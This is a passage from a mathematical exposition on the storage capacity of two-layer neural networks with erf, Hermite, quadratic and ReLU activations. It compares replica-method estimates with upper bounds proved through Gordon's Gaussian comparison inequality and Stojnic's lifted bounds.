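which agrees with the effective overlap that Annesi and colleagues list for this function. Its slope at q = 1 is D, and its value there is σ²:

D = 4s²/(π√(1 + 4s²))

σ² = (2/π) arcsin(2s²/(1 + 2s²)).

The symmetric capacity is therefore

α_RS = 4s² / [√(1 + 4s²) · arcsin(2s²/(1 + 2s²))].

When s is close to zero, the arcsine is close to 2s² and the capacity is 2, as for a perceptron. The formula gives 2.451 again at s = 1 and about 13.6 at s = 10. For large s, the square root is close to 2s and the arcsine is close to π/2, so the capacity is about 4s/π and grows without limit.

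The linear growth comes entirely from D. Making the curve s times steeper multiplies its squared slope near zero by s², but the steep part covers a range of inputs s times narrower. The average squared slope therefore grows like s, while the variance cannot exceed 1.

Longer weights have the same effect as a steeper sigmoid, so the finite capacity of erf networks depends on the rule that every weight vector has length √n. Without this rule, an erf network with very long weights could approximate any sign network, so its capacity would be at least the sign network's. In a ReLU network, by contrast, lengthening all the weights by the same factor only rescales the output total s and doesn't change any label.

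### Why most of the growth is illusory

The symmetric capacity depends on the effective overlap only through its slope at q = 1, so it reflects how well a hidden unit distinguishes two almost identical solutions. For a steep sigmoid, this slope is a poor measure of how well the unit distinguishes solutions that are further apart.

For s = 10 and two solutions with overlap q = 0.9, the effective overlap (the correlation between the unit's activations in the two solutions) is 0.75. It would be 0.32 if it kept falling at its initial rate from q = 1. For a sign unit it is 0.71, so the steep sigmoid separates these two solutions slightly less well than a sign unit does. The initial rate is accurate only when 1 − q is much smaller than 1/(2s²), which for s = 10 means weight vectors much less than 6° apart.

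In the symmetric calculation, every pair of solutions becomes this close at capacity. When the solutions form clusters, only pairs in the same cluster become this close, and the extra steepness has little effect on the other pairs.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan limit the one-step capacity by setting q₀, the overlap between clusters, to zero, as in the ReLU calculation. This leaves one free parameter, the ratio r, which measures how tight the clusters are.

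With q₀ = 0, we can read the one-step formula as a count. Divide the weight sphere into patches that each cover a fraction (1 + r)^(−N/2) of it, so that there are about (1 + r)^(N/2) patches. For each pattern, a patch passes a soft test of whether it contains weights that store the pattern. Its average score is

p(r) = ½[1 + 1/√(1 + rσ²/D)].

With P = αN patterns, the expected number of surviving patches is about (1 + r)^(N/2) · p(r)^P. When this number is exponentially small, no solutions should be left. The capacity can therefore be at most

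log(1 + r) / (2 log[1/p(r)]).

Now set r equal to the symmetric capacity α_RS = 2D/σ². Then rσ²/D is 2, and p is ½(1 + 1/√3) ≈ 0.789 for every activation function. The limit becomes

α_1 ≤ log(1 + α_RS) / (2 log(1/0.789)) ≈ 2.11 · log(1 + α_RS),

with natural logarithms. Raising the symmetric capacity increases the number of patches that could contain a solution, but each further pattern removes about a fifth of them. The number of patterns needed to eliminate them all therefore grows only like a logarithm.

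Choosing the best r for each steepness tightens the limit further.

| Steepness s | Symmetric capacity | Limit on one-step capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 3.19 |
| 5 | 7.25 | 4.19 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 4.92 |
| 100 | 128 | 7.16 |

The symmetric capacity is below 2.5 in the first two rows, so the limit gives no improvement, but symmetry breaking still lowers the capacity. For erf itself, the full minimum of 2.375 is at q₀ ≈ 0.755, far from zero.

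The difference is large for steep curves. Increasing s from 10 to 100 multiplies the symmetric capacity by more than nine but raises the limit by less than 50%.

The true growth is slower still. For extremely steep curves, moving q₀ towards 1 as s increases gives a smaller limit than q₀ = 0. With 1 − q₀ ≈ 1/ln s, the leading terms of the one-step formula give a limit of about 3.6√(ln s). This has the same form as the growth law for sign networks, with the steepness s in place of the number of hidden units K. The new estimate does not improve on the table at s = 100, where it is 7.7, but it does at s = 10,000.

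The resemblance makes sense because a network stops behaving like an infinitely wide sign network either when K is finite, so that two very similar solutions differ in only a few votes, or when s is finite, so that they fall within the rounded part of the step. In both cases, the advantage of the jump disappears once solutions are closer than some small distance, and the capacity depends only weakly on that distance.

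### Activations that oscillate

A steep sigmoid has a large D because it rises sharply in one place, while a high-degree Hermite polynomial has a large D because it goes up and down many times. He_k has an effective overlap of q^k and, as shown earlier, a symmetric capacity of 2k.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan minimised the one-step formula numerically for these polynomials. From degree 3 upwards, the best q₀ is almost zero because q^k is tiny unless q is close to 1. The limit obtained by setting q₀ = 0 is therefore close to the one-step capacity. At degree 10, for example, two solutions with overlap 0.5 have an effective overlap of only 0.001, so clusters can share much of their weights and still produce nearly unrelated outputs.

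| Degree k | Symmetric capacity 2k | Limit on one-step capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.95 |
| 10 | 20 | 5.34 |
| 100 | 200 | 7.57 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 9.60 |

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan write in their main text that the one-step capacity grows more slowly than logarithmically, and in their appendix that it grows roughly as log k. The table shows why both descriptions can seem right. Going from degree 10 to 100 adds 2.2 to the limit, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 2.0. The gain per tenfold increase keeps shrinking but levels off at about 1.7, so the limit eventually grows like log k.

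The table also shows that He₁₀₀, which crosses zero a hundred times, has a limit only slightly above that of a sigmoid with s = 100, which crosses zero once. At q₀ = 0, the limit depends on the activation only through D/σ², so it doesn't matter whether a large D comes from one steep rise or from many gentler ones.

### Sparse inputs

Sparse inputs lower the zero-margin capacity with erf but not with ReLU (see the section on smooth activations), and the steepness formula shows how quickly the erf capacity falls. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan model sparsity by giving the ±1 inputs a mean of ρ. For example, if 5% of the inputs are active, 5% have one value and 95% the other, so ρ is 0.9.

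The bias affects both the mean and the variance of a hidden unit's weighted sum. The mean is ρ times the sum of the unit's weights, divided by √n. If all the hidden units had a large mean in the same direction, their contributions would add up and the network would give nearly every pattern the same label. When both labels are equally common, each unit's weights must therefore almost cancel, so the mean is close to zero in a wide network. The bias still reduces the variance to 1 − ρ².

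For a sigmoid, narrowing the range of inputs has the same effect as making the curve gentler, so the steepness formula applies with s replaced by s√(1 − ρ²).

| Share of inputs active | Effective steepness of erf | Symmetric capacity with erf | Symmetric capacity with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.451 | 2.934 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 2.054 | 2.934 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 2.004 | 2.934 |

Any activation with a convergent power series around zero and a nonzero slope there falls back to the perceptron's capacity in the same way, because it is almost straight over a narrow range. This includes tanh and swish, even though the graph of swish looks much like ReLU's.

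With ReLU, shrinking the input shrinks the output by the same factor, which has no effect at zero margin. Shrinking the input to a sign function has no effect either, because the output depends only on the input's sign.

A steep sigmoid keeps some of its effective steepness unless the inputs are very sparse. With s = 10 and 1% of the inputs active, the effective steepness is still about 2, and the symmetric capacity is 3.5 instead of 13.6. Making the weights about five times as long would undo this loss completely, as would subtracting the mean from the inputs and rescaling them to variance 1.

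At a fixed positive margin, the capacity with ReLU or one of these smooth activations falls in proportion to 1 − ρ² when the inputs are very sparse.

These results assume that the two labels remain equally common. Gardner showed that if the labels become extremely unequal along with the inputs, a perceptron can store a number of patterns that grows faster than N. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan consider such a precise match between inputs and labels unrealistic for most classification tasks.

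## The quadratic activation: upper bounds proved by Gordon's comparison

The capacities given so far for ReLU and the smooth nonlinear activations come mainly from the replica method, which is not rigorous. In 1985 Yehoram Gordon proved an inequality between Gaussian processes that gives upper bounds on capacity without replicas. Stojnic has worked out these bounds for treelike networks of any width. They are easiest to follow for the quadratic activation, g(x) = x², where the main steps can be done by hand.

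### The replica values

Apart from a constant, x² is a multiple of the Hermite polynomial of degree 2, and its effective overlap is Q(q) = 2q². The slope is 2x, so D = 4. The variance is σ² = 3 − 1 = 2. In a wide treelike network, the symmetric capacity is therefore

α_RS = 2D/σ² = 4,

twice the perceptron's. The quadratic also does well at positive margins. Scaled so that D = 1, it has a symmetric capacity of 0.67 at a margin of 1, compared with 0.61 for ReLU and 0.52 for a linear unit.

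With one step of replica symmetry breaking, the capacity drops to 3.375. This is a reduction of 16%, compared with 9% for ReLU and 3% for erf. The correction is large because the symmetric assumption fails very early. For small q, the formula for F(q) becomes

F(q) ≈ −α log 2 + (¼ − α/π) q².

Below a load of π/4 ≈ 0.79, the minimum is at q = 0. Two random solutions are then perpendicular, and the typical volume per weight equals the average volume, which was never the case for the perceptron. Above this load, the overlap q is positive. The curvature term q Q″/Q′ from the stability condition in the ReLU section is exactly 1 for the quadratic, and the constraint term is positive, so the symmetric solution becomes unstable as soon as q becomes positive. With ReLU, it remains stable up to a load of 1.72.

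Clusters of solutions are also further apart than with ReLU. Reversing all the weights of one hidden unit does not change its output, so every solution has 2^K equivalent copies. Even with the signs chosen to bring two clusters closest, their overlap at the one-step capacity is only 0.28, an angle of about 73°, compared with 41° for ReLU. Setting the overlap between clusters to zero changes the capacity only slightly, from 3.375 to 3.381.

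Annesi and colleagues calculated the capacity with full replica symmetry breaking for four activations, but not for the quadratic. Stojnic took the calculation that gave 3.375 one step further, allowing three different overlaps, and obtained 3.3669. For ReLU, the same calculation gives 2.6534, which is 0.1% above the 2.6504 obtained with full breaking. If the quadratic behaves similarly, its capacity with full breaking is about 3.36 or 3.37.

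### Gordon's inequality

Take a table of Gaussian numbers, find the largest number in each row, and then take the smallest of these row maxima. Gordon's inequality compares this min–max for two tables, A and B. All entries have mean zero, and each entry of A has the same variance as the corresponding entry of B. Suppose that

- entries in the same row have at least as large a covariance in A as in B, and
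- entries in different rows have at most as large a covariance in A as in B.

Then the average min–max of A is no larger than that of B.

Two 2×2 tables of standard Gaussian numbers show why. In table A, the two entries of each row are identical and the rows are independent. The min–max is then the smaller of two independent Gaussian numbers, which averages −0.56. In table B, the two entries of a row are independent and the second row is a copy of the first, so the min–max is the larger of two independent Gaussian numbers, which averages +0.56. Table A has the lower min–max because correlation within a row makes a large row maximum less likely, and independence between rows gives more chances of a small one.

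The inequality also holds for probabilities. For any threshold, the min–max of A is no more likely to exceed it than the min–max of B. The lifted bounds below are based on this stronger form.

### Storage as a distance

To apply the inequality, Stojnic writes the storage problem as a min–max. For a single hidden unit, the simplest case, let X be the matrix whose P rows are the input patterns, with independent standard Gaussian entries, and let w be the weight vector, scaled to length 1. The vector Xw contains the unit's weighted sum for each pattern. Let t be any list of sums that would give every pattern the right label, and let d be the smallest distance between Xw and t over all choices of w and t. If the network can store the patterns, d is zero.

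The length of a vector is its largest dot product with any vector λ of length 1, so

d = min over w and t, of the max over λ, of λ · (Xw − t).

Each choice of w and t corresponds to a row of Gordon's table, and each λ to a column. The difficult part is λ · Xw, because the same random matrix appears in every entry. Its covariance between two entries is

(λ · λ′)(w · w′).

The comparison replaces this term with λ · a + w · b, where a and b are independent Gaussian vectors with P and N entries. The new covariance is

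λ · λ′ + w · w′.

The variances do not match yet, since the first expression gives 1 and the second gives 2. Adding a single independent Gaussian number g to every entry of the original table fixes this by raising all its covariances by 1. The original covariance now exceeds the new one by

(1 − λ · λ′)(1 − w · w′).

This difference is zero within a row, where w = w′, and never negative between rows. The new table therefore has the smaller average min–max. Since g averages to zero,

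average of d ≥ average of min max [λ · (a − t) + w · b].

The right side is easy to solve. The maximum over λ turns the first term into the distance |a − t|. The minimum over w makes the second term −|b|, which is close to −√N. What remains is to choose the allowed list t closest to a, and this can be done one pattern at a time. Let z be the squared distance from a pattern's random sum to the nearest sum that gives the right label. Adding up z over all patterns gives about P · E[z], where E[z] is the average of z. To leading order,

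average of d ≥ √(P · E[z]) − √N.

If the load P/N is greater than 1/E[z], the right side is positive and grows like √N. The distance d varies only by an amount of order 1 between data sets, because changing X by some length changes d by at most that length. Almost every data set therefore has a positive d, which means the network cannot store it.

With K hidden units, each unit has its own block of inputs and weights, and each pattern has a list of K sums. The comparison replaces each block's matrix with its own pair of Gaussian vectors. The vectors that replace b still have N entries in total, so the result has the same form. At every width,

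α_c ≤ 1/E[z],

where z is now the squared distance from a list of K independent standard Gaussian numbers to the nearest list that gives the right label.

In the simplified problem, the patterns start with random sums, and N weights can correct a total squared distance of at most N. If the average squared correction per pattern is E[z], the weights can fit at most N/E[z] patterns. E[z] is the same "average squared shortfall" that determined the replica-symmetric capacities of the perceptron and the sign network. Stojnic used this argument to prove the upper bounds of 4.025 for three sign units and 5.769 for five.

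The proof requires Gaussian inputs, because Gordon's inequality does not apply directly to inputs of ±1.

### The linear unit

For a linear network, the label depends only on the sum of the K values divided by √K, which is a standard Gaussian. The smallest correction of a wrong label changes all K values equally until their sum is zero, so z is the perceptron's squared shortfall. Its average is ½, so the bound is 2 at every width.

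When the problem is convex, the upper bound is also the exact capacity. Swapping the minimum over w and the maximum over λ then doesn't change the answer, so Gordon's inequality applies in both directions and gives a matching lower bound. Stojnic uses this argument to show that a linear treelike network has a capacity of exactly 2, however many hidden units it has. With a nonlinear activation, the allowed lists generally do not form a convex set, so the argument proves only the upper bound.

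### The quadratic unit

Half of the quadratic units have an output weight of +1 and half have −1. For each pattern, let R₊ be the Euclidean norm of the vector of K/2 sums in the positive group, and R₋ the corresponding norm for the negative group. The total s is proportional to R₊² − R₋², so the network classifies a pattern with label +1 correctly when R₊ is larger than R₋.

If R₋ is larger, the cheapest correction stretches the positive list and shrinks the negative one until their lengths meet halfway. Each length changes by (R₋ − R₊)/2, which gives

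z = (R₋ − R₊)²/2.

The length of a list of m independent standard Gaussian numbers is a chi variable with m degrees of freedom, written χ. Here m = K/2. The squared difference between two independent copies averages 2 Var(χ), and half of this average comes from cases where R₋ is larger. Therefore E[z] = Var(χ)/2, and the bound is

α_c ≤ 2/Var(χ).

With two hidden units, χ is the absolute value of a single Gaussian number and has variance 1 − 2/π, so the bound is 2π/(π − 2), or about 5.504. Stojnic's numerical value, 5.498, is slightly too low. With four units, the variance is 2 − π/2 and the bound is 4/(4 − π).

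| Hidden units K | Var(χ) | Upper bound on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.363 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 0.429 | 4.66 |
| 10 | 0.473 | 4.23 |
| 20 | 0.487 | 4.11 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 4 |

For wide networks, the bound is approximately 4 + 2/K, so a few tens of units are enough to bring it close to the symmetric replica value.

The two-unit network is a special case. Because h₁² − h₂² = (h₁ − h₂)(h₁ + h₂), its output is the product of the signs of two weighted sums, as in a parity machine with two hidden units. Both networks have the same distribution of z, so they have the same bound.

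### Two hidden units in a plane

When K = 2, each pattern's sums h₁ and h₂ are the coordinates of a random point in a plane. The points that give the wrong label fill one or more wedges with their tips at the origin, and z is the squared distance to the nearest edge of the wedge. A line down the middle of each wedge divides it into two halves, each belonging to one edge. A half-wedge of angle β contributes

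(1/π) · [β/2 − sin(2β)/4]

to E[z]. The whole calculation then consists of finding the angles.

For a linear network, the wedge is a half-plane, which splits into two halves of 90° each. For quadratic units and a label of +1, the wrong points are those where |h₂| > |h₁|. They form two wedges of 90° each, which split into four halves of 45° each.

For ReLU units with output weights +1 and −1, the label +1 is wrong if h₂ is positive and greater than h₁. These points form a single wedge of 135°. A point can leave it in two ways. Lowering h₂ to zero switches the negative unit off, while moving h₁ and h₂ towards each other makes their contributions cancel. The two halves have an angle of 67.5° each, so

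E[z] = (3π − 2√2)/(8π) ≈ 0.262,

and the bound is 8π/(3π − 2√2) ≈ 3.81.

| Activation | Region giving the wrong label | E[z] | Upper bound at K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One wedge of 180° | 0.500 | 2 |
| ReLU | One wedge of 135° | 0.262 | 3.81 |
| Quadratic | Two wedges of 90° | 0.182 | 5.50 |

The ReLU bound depends on how we count patterns for which both units are off and s is exactly zero. Stojnic's condition is that s must not have the wrong sign, so a pattern with s = 0 counts as stored whatever its label. This can only make storage easier, so the upper bound remains valid, but with two units it changes the bound greatly.

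Suppose instead that the network outputs +1 whenever s is zero. Every pattern with label −1 must then switch on the negative unit. There are about P/2 such patterns, and the unit has N/2 weights. Finding weights that give a positive sum on all of these patterns is an ordinary perceptron problem with load P/N, which has a solution only up to a load of 2. The network's capacity therefore cannot exceed 2, far below 3.81. If s must have the right sign for both labels, as in the definition of storage used for the replica calculations at zero margin, the upper bound from the comparison falls to 4/3, because the quadrant where both units are off becomes part of the forbidden region and E[z] rises to ¾.

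With more ReLU units, finding the nearest allowed list is harder because the best correction may switch some units on and others off. Stojnic gives a bound of about 3.1 for four units and uses simulations for wider networks. As the width grows, the bound approaches 2.934, the replica-symmetric value. The treatment of s = 0 becomes unimportant in this limit because all K units are off for only one random input in 2^K.

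### Why wide networks give the replica value

In a wide network, no individual sum has to move far to correct a label. Stojnic uses this to find the distance for any activation with a well-behaved slope. Let S be the total v₁g(h₁) + … + v_K g(h_K) before division by √K, and suppose that the label is +1 but S is negative. Changing each h_k slightly changes S at a rate of v_k g′(h_k). The fastest way to raise S is to change each sum in proportion to its own rate, which gives an increase of

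√(g′(h₁)² + … + g′(h_K)²) ≈ √(KD)

per unit of distance. The required distance is therefore about |S|/√(KD). S has a variance of Kσ² and is negative half of the time, so

E[z] ≈ ½ · Kσ²/(KD) = σ²/(2D),

and the bound is 2D/σ².

The linear approximation becomes exact in the limit because the correction has a total length of order 1 and is spread over K sums, so each sum moves by only about 1/√K. This argument fails for sign units because their slope is zero except at the jump.

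The agreement with the replica formula also holds for networks that are not wide. In the symmetric calculation, solutions near capacity are almost identical to one another. A pattern's K sums consist of a part that all solutions share and a small individual part with variance δ = 1 − q. If the shared part gives the wrong label, the individual part must move the sums by a squared distance z to correct it, which happens with probability roughly e^(−z/(2δ)). The logarithm of this probability averages −E[z]/(2δ). Multiplied by the load, this average cancels the entropy term 1/(2δ) when the load is 1/E[z], the same value that Gordon's comparison gives.

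The symmetric replica capacity at zero margin is thus an upper bound at every width, even where the symmetric assumption is wrong, as it is for the quadratic activation above a load of 0.79.

### Lifting

The plain comparison uses only averages and discards the extra number g. Stojnic's "lifted" version compares averages of exponentials, where g makes a difference.

For a single hidden unit, Gordon's inequality for probabilities implies that d + g is at least as likely as |a − t| − |b| to exceed any threshold, where t is again the allowed list nearest to a. For any c > 0, the average of e^(−c(d + g)) is therefore no larger than the average of e^(−c|a − t| + c|b|). The average of e^(−cg) is e^(c²/2), and e^(−cd) equals 1 whenever the network can store the patterns. It follows that

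probability of storage ≤ e^(−c²/2) · average of e^(c|b|) · average of e^(−c|a − t|).

When c is of order √N, the first factor is exponentially small, which tightens the bound. The other two factors loosen it, because their exponentials give extra weight to unusually long b and to patterns that happen to need little correction. The best c balances these effects, and letting c/√N go to zero recovers the plain bound.

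With several hidden units, the extra term depends on how λ is divided among them. Stojnic relies on a theorem from an earlier paper on sign networks for this case and obtains a condition of the same form. After some algebra, the condition simplifies to

α_c ≤ smallest value, over r > 0, of log(1 + r) / (2 log[1/p(r)]),

where p(r) is the average of e^(−rz/2). When r is small, the ratio is 1/E[z], so the lifted bound can never be worse than the plain one.

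This is the patch-counting formula from the section on the error function, where it gave an upper bound only on the one-step replica capacity of wide networks. Lifting proves that it bounds the network's actual capacity at any width.

For two quadratic units, the average is again an integral over wedges:

p(r) = ½ + (2/π) · arctan(√(1 + r)) / √(1 + r).

At r = 14, for instance, p is 0.717 and the ratio is 1.354/0.333, or 4.06, close to the minimum. The table gives Stojnic's values for the quadratic and ReLU activations. The lifted value for sign units comes from substituting the distribution of z for three units into the formula.

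| Activation | Hidden units | Plain bound | Lifted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2 | 5.50 | 4.065 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 4.66 | 3.657 |
| Quadratic | Infinite | 4 | 3.381 |
| ReLU, with s = 0 counted as stored | 2 | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| ReLU | Infinite | 2.934 | 2.850 |
| Sign | 3 | 4.025 | 3.45 |

Lifting lowers the plain bound by about a quarter for two quadratic units but does not lower it for two ReLU units. Expanding the formula for small r shows that the bound starts to fall only if the variance of z is less than twice its mean. The ratio of variance to mean is 1.07 for two quadratic units and 1.25 for a wide quadratic network, so lifting helps in both cases. The ratio is 2.006 for two ReLU units, just above the limit, and 2.5 for a linear network, where lifting cannot help because the plain bound of 2 is already exact.

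For three sign units, the lifted bound is much closer than the plain bound to the one-step replica estimate of about 3. The plain bound grows like √K, so it improves on Mitchison and Durbin's counting bound only for networks of up to five sign units. According to Stojnic, the lifted bound improves on the counting bound at every width.

### Whether wider networks store less

Both the plain and the lifted bounds for quadratic units are highest at two hidden units and fall as the network widens. Stojnic finds the same pattern in the plain bounds for ReLU, calls it "contrary to the common wisdom", and suggests that making the hidden layer ever wider may not always be a good way to increase memory.

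Widening the hidden layer of a treelike network divides the same N inputs and weights among more units, so there is no obvious reason for the capacity to rise. It does rise with sign units, but stays at 2 with linear units.

A falling upper bound does not prove that the capacity falls as the network gets wider. The capacity of a two-unit quadratic network is at most 4.065, but it could be below the replica value of about 3.37 for wide networks. Proving a decline would require a lower bound for two units that exceeds an upper bound for a wider network.

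For ReLU, the upper bound falls from 3.81 at two units to 2.93 at infinite width, but the capacity itself is higher at infinite width if the replica value of 2.65 is right. A two-unit network that gives a definite output at s = 0 has a capacity of at most 2, as shown above. The two-unit bound is higher than this because it counts patterns with s = 0 as stored.

The quadratic activation does not have this problem, because s is almost never exactly zero. Two quadratic units might plausibly store a lot because their output is that of a parity machine, in which changing the sign of either factor changes the label. In a wider quadratic network, the total averages over many units, so changing one of them rarely changes the label. This argument is heuristic, and the bounds cannot confirm it.

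### How much of the theory is proved

For linear units, the capacity of 2 is a theorem. For ReLU, quadratic and sign units, the plain comparison proves an upper bound at every width. This bound equals the symmetric replica value when the replica calculation treats s = 0 the same way. Lifting lowers some of these bounds. For a wide quadratic network, it proves an upper bound of 3.381, which is 0.2% above the one-step replica value of 3.375.

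The values below 3.381 have a different status. Stojnic's *Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks* extends lifting to a hierarchy of comparisons that split the Gaussian vectors into several independent parts. The sizes of these parts play the same role as the overlaps in replica symmetry breaking. The second and third levels of this hierarchy give the quadratic values of 3.375 and 3.3669.

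The paper's main theorem states that storage fails above the calculated load and succeeds below it. But the theorem assumes what Stojnic calls the "complete" frame of an earlier paper, under which the comparison becomes an equality. The claim that the result is "exact" therefore depends on that assumption and on numerical solutions to a system of equations at each level. Stojnic stops at the third level because the values have almost stopped changing. A variant of the theorem replaces one of the conditions with a maximum and gives the same numbers, but it also assumes a version of that frame.

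An unconditional proof of these capacities would need a matching lower bound, showing that solutions exist almost up to the calculated load. Gordon's comparison does not provide one here, because exchanging the minimum and the maximum requires convexity. The lower bounds that Stojnic cites establish only how capacity scales with the size of the network. For example, Eric Baum argued in 1988 that a fully connected network with one hidden layer can store on the order of NK patterns. Such results do not determine the constant, so they cannot distinguish a capacity of 3.37 from one of 2.65.

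The second-moment calculation from the section on the linear activation gives a weak lower bound of π/4 ≈ 0.79 on the capacity of wide quadratic networks. Below this load, the average of V², where V is the volume of solutions, is only a constant multiple of the square of the average of V. Solutions therefore exist with at least some fixed positive probability. Above this load, the average of V² grows exponentially faster than the square of the average, and the argument fails. The evidence for where the capacity lies between 0.79 and the proved upper bound of 3.381 comes from the replica method and Stojnic's conditional theorem.

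## Fully connected networks: hidden units that divide the work

Nishiyama and Ohzeki carried out the replica calculation for wide fully connected networks with ReLU and smooth activations. The capacity, now defined as the number of patterns divided by the number of weights, NK, is again finite. The activations rank in the opposite order from treelike networks, so the error function has the largest capacity and the quadratic the smallest.

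### Overlaps between different units

A single overlap q was enough for treelike networks, but hidden units that share their inputs can also resemble one another. Nishiyama and Ohzeki therefore use three overlaps, each calculated after multiplying every weight vector w_k by its output weight v_k, which is +1 for half of the units and −1 for the other half:

- q compares the same unit in two solutions.
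- c compares two different units in the same solution.
- d compares two different units in two different solutions.

They find that

c = −1/(K − 1) and d = −q/(K − 1).

Two units with the same output weight thus have slightly opposed weight vectors, and two units with opposite output weights have slightly aligned ones. No set of K vectors of equal length can have a more negative common overlap, because the squared length of their sum is proportional to 1 + (K − 1)c, which would then be negative. At c = −1/(K − 1) the sum is exactly zero:

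v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2 + … + v_K w_K = 0.

Three such vectors point 120° apart. With 100 units the angle is only 90.6°, but the small negative correlations between the vectors are together enough to bring their sum close to zero. If the 100 vectors were exactly perpendicular, their sum would be ten times as long as each of them.

The vectors in the second solution sum to zero, so the overlaps of any one unit in the first solution with all K units in the second also sum to zero. This gives q + (K − 1)d = 0, so d = −q/(K − 1).

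Nishiyama and Ohzeki call the negative correlation a division of labour, in which different units memorise different patterns. It also occurs in fully connected sign networks (see the section on the sign activation).

### Why the linear part cancels

The purpose of the cancellation becomes clear when we split the activation into Hermite components. The component of degree 1 is mx, where m is the average slope of g. Added up over all hidden units, these linear components give

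(m/√K) · (v_1 h_1 + … + v_K h_K),

which is the output of a single perceptron whose weight vector is proportional to the sum of the v_k w_k. This perceptron has only N weights, but the network has αNK patterns to store, so the perceptron's load is αK. With 100 hidden units and α = 3, that is 300 patterns per weight, against a capacity of 2. Pointing its weights along the average of all the labelled inputs would give the right sign for only about 52% of the patterns.

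At such loads, the linear part is almost entirely noise that the rest of s must outweigh. Cancelling it removes this noise and fixes only N of the NK weights. In a treelike network, the linear part is also equivalent to a perceptron with N weights, but there are only αN patterns, so it helps fit them and there is no reason to cancel it.

Nishiyama and Ohzeki report the same c at every load. At zero margin and low load, however, the leading term of their volume formula does not depend on the size of the linear part, because a random s has the right sign half the time. The argument for complete cancellation is therefore much stronger near capacity, where the capacity formula depends on it.

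### The capacity formula

The correlation c between units hardly affects the higher-degree components. The contribution of the degree-k component to the variance of s changes by a fraction (K − 1)cᵏ or less. For k = 1 this fraction is −1, so the linear part disappears. For k = 2 and K = 100 units, it is about 1%.

The replica formula F(q) is therefore the same as for a treelike network, except that Q(q) − m²q replaces the effective overlap Q(q) and σ² − m² replaces the variance σ². The new terms are the effective overlap and variance of g(x) − mx, which is the activation with its linear part removed. So a wide fully connected network has the same calculated capacity per weight as a wide treelike network that uses g(x) − mx as its activation. This also holds with one step of replica symmetry breaking.

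At zero margin, the symmetric capacity is

α_RS = 2(D − m²)/(σ² − m²).

In terms of the Hermite coefficients, m is g₁, so

α_RS = 2 · Σ k g_k² / Σ g_k², with both sums starting at k = 2.

This is twice the average degree of the nonlinear components. The lowest possible average is 2, so the symmetric capacity is at least 4 for any nonlinear activation, and it equals 4 only for a polynomial of degree 2. In a treelike network, the corresponding minimum is 2. For a linear activation, the formula becomes 0/0. The network is then equivalent to a perceptron with N weights, so its capacity is 2N patterns, or only 2/K for each of the network's KN weights.

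For ReLU, m = ½, so g(x) − mx = |x|/2. This is the V-shaped function from the section on ReLU, and its symmetric capacity is 2π/(π − 2), or about 5.504.

| Activation | Treelike, symmetric | Treelike, one-step | Fully connected, symmetric | Fully connected, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 4 | 3.375 | 4 | 3.375 |
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 5.504 | 3.812 |
| erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 7.223 | 4.186 |

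The order reverses because the linear part of the activation function counts towards the average degree in one architecture but not in the other. For erf, the linear part supplies 91% of the variance and lowers the average degree to 1.23. Erf is odd, so its remaining terms all have degree 3 or higher, and their average degree is 3.61. For ReLU, the linear part supplies 73% of the variance, and the remaining terms have an average degree of 2.75. The quadratic has no linear part, so its values are the same in both architectures.

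The correction for symmetry breaking lowers the capacity much more here than in treelike networks, by 31% rather than 9% for ReLU and by 42% rather than 3% for erf. Without the nearly straight part, the activations of two similar solutions differ much more. For erf, setting the overlap between clusters to zero in the one-step formula already gives 4.186, so different clusters barely overlap. The corrected capacities rank the activation functions in the same order as the symmetric ones but are much closer together.

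All these values come from the replica method, but Stojnic's proved bounds apply to treelike networks. Further steps of symmetry breaking would probably lower the fully connected values a little more.

### Other activations and positive margins

The symmetric formula gives about 7.1 for tanh, close to its value for erf, but only about 4.1 for swish, well below its value for ReLU. The nonlinear part of swish is almost purely quadratic, while ReLU's kink adds components of higher degree.

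The symmetric capacity differs most between the two architectures for the standard logistic function, rising from 2.07 in a treelike network to about 6.2 in a fully connected one. Close to zero, the function is a straight line plus a small cubic term, and a pure cubic has a capacity of 6.

However, that term accounts for only 1.6% of the logistic function's variance. Once the linear part cancels, s is typically about an eighth of its former size, so even a modest margin is hard to reach. The same effect lowers the capacity of ReLU and erf at a margin of 1.

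| Activation | Treelike, κ = 1 | Fully connected, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| erf | 0.39 | 0.14 |

These are symmetric values for the activations in their standard form. If the margin instead measures how far an input can move before the output changes, cancelling the linear part helps, because it also makes s less sensitive to the input. The typical length of the gradient of s falls from √D to √(D − m²). When each network's activation is scaled to make this length 1, the ReLU capacity at a margin of 1 is 0.74 in the fully connected network and 0.61 in the treelike one.

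### Exchanging hidden units

If two hidden units have the same output weight, swapping their weight vectors does not change the network's output. Every solution therefore has a huge number of equivalent copies that differ only in which unit holds which weights. As Nishiyama and Ohzeki use the term, permutation symmetry holds when a solution and its copies lie in the same connected region, and breaks when they lie in separate regions.

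The overlaps q and d show which case applies. If typical solutions can move between copies, unit 1 in one solution is no more similar to unit 1 in another than to unit 2, so q = d. Since d = −q/(K − 1), both are then zero. Breaking the symmetry makes q positive.

To find where this happens at zero margin, we can expand F for small q:

F(q) ≈ −α log 2 + (¼ − αρ/π) q²,

where ρ is the share of the nonlinear variance that has degree 2. The first part of the bracket comes from the entropy term and the second from the pattern term. As long as the bracket is positive, q = 0 is a minimum. It turns negative at a load of

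π/(4ρ) = (π/2)(σ² − m²)/a²,

where a is the average of g″. For the quadratic, ρ is 1 and this load is π/4 ≈ 0.785, the same load at which the overlap becomes positive in a treelike quadratic network. For ReLU, g″ is a spike at the kink with an average of 1/√(2π), which gives ρ = 0.876 and a load of 0.897. In both cases q grows gradually from zero.

The average of g″ is zero for erf and every other odd function, so q = 0 is always a local minimum and the transition must be abrupt. According to Nishiyama and Ohzeki, a second minimum appears at a load of 3.949, with q ≈ 0.41. It becomes the lower of the two at 4.142, where the overlap q jumps from 0 to about 0.59.

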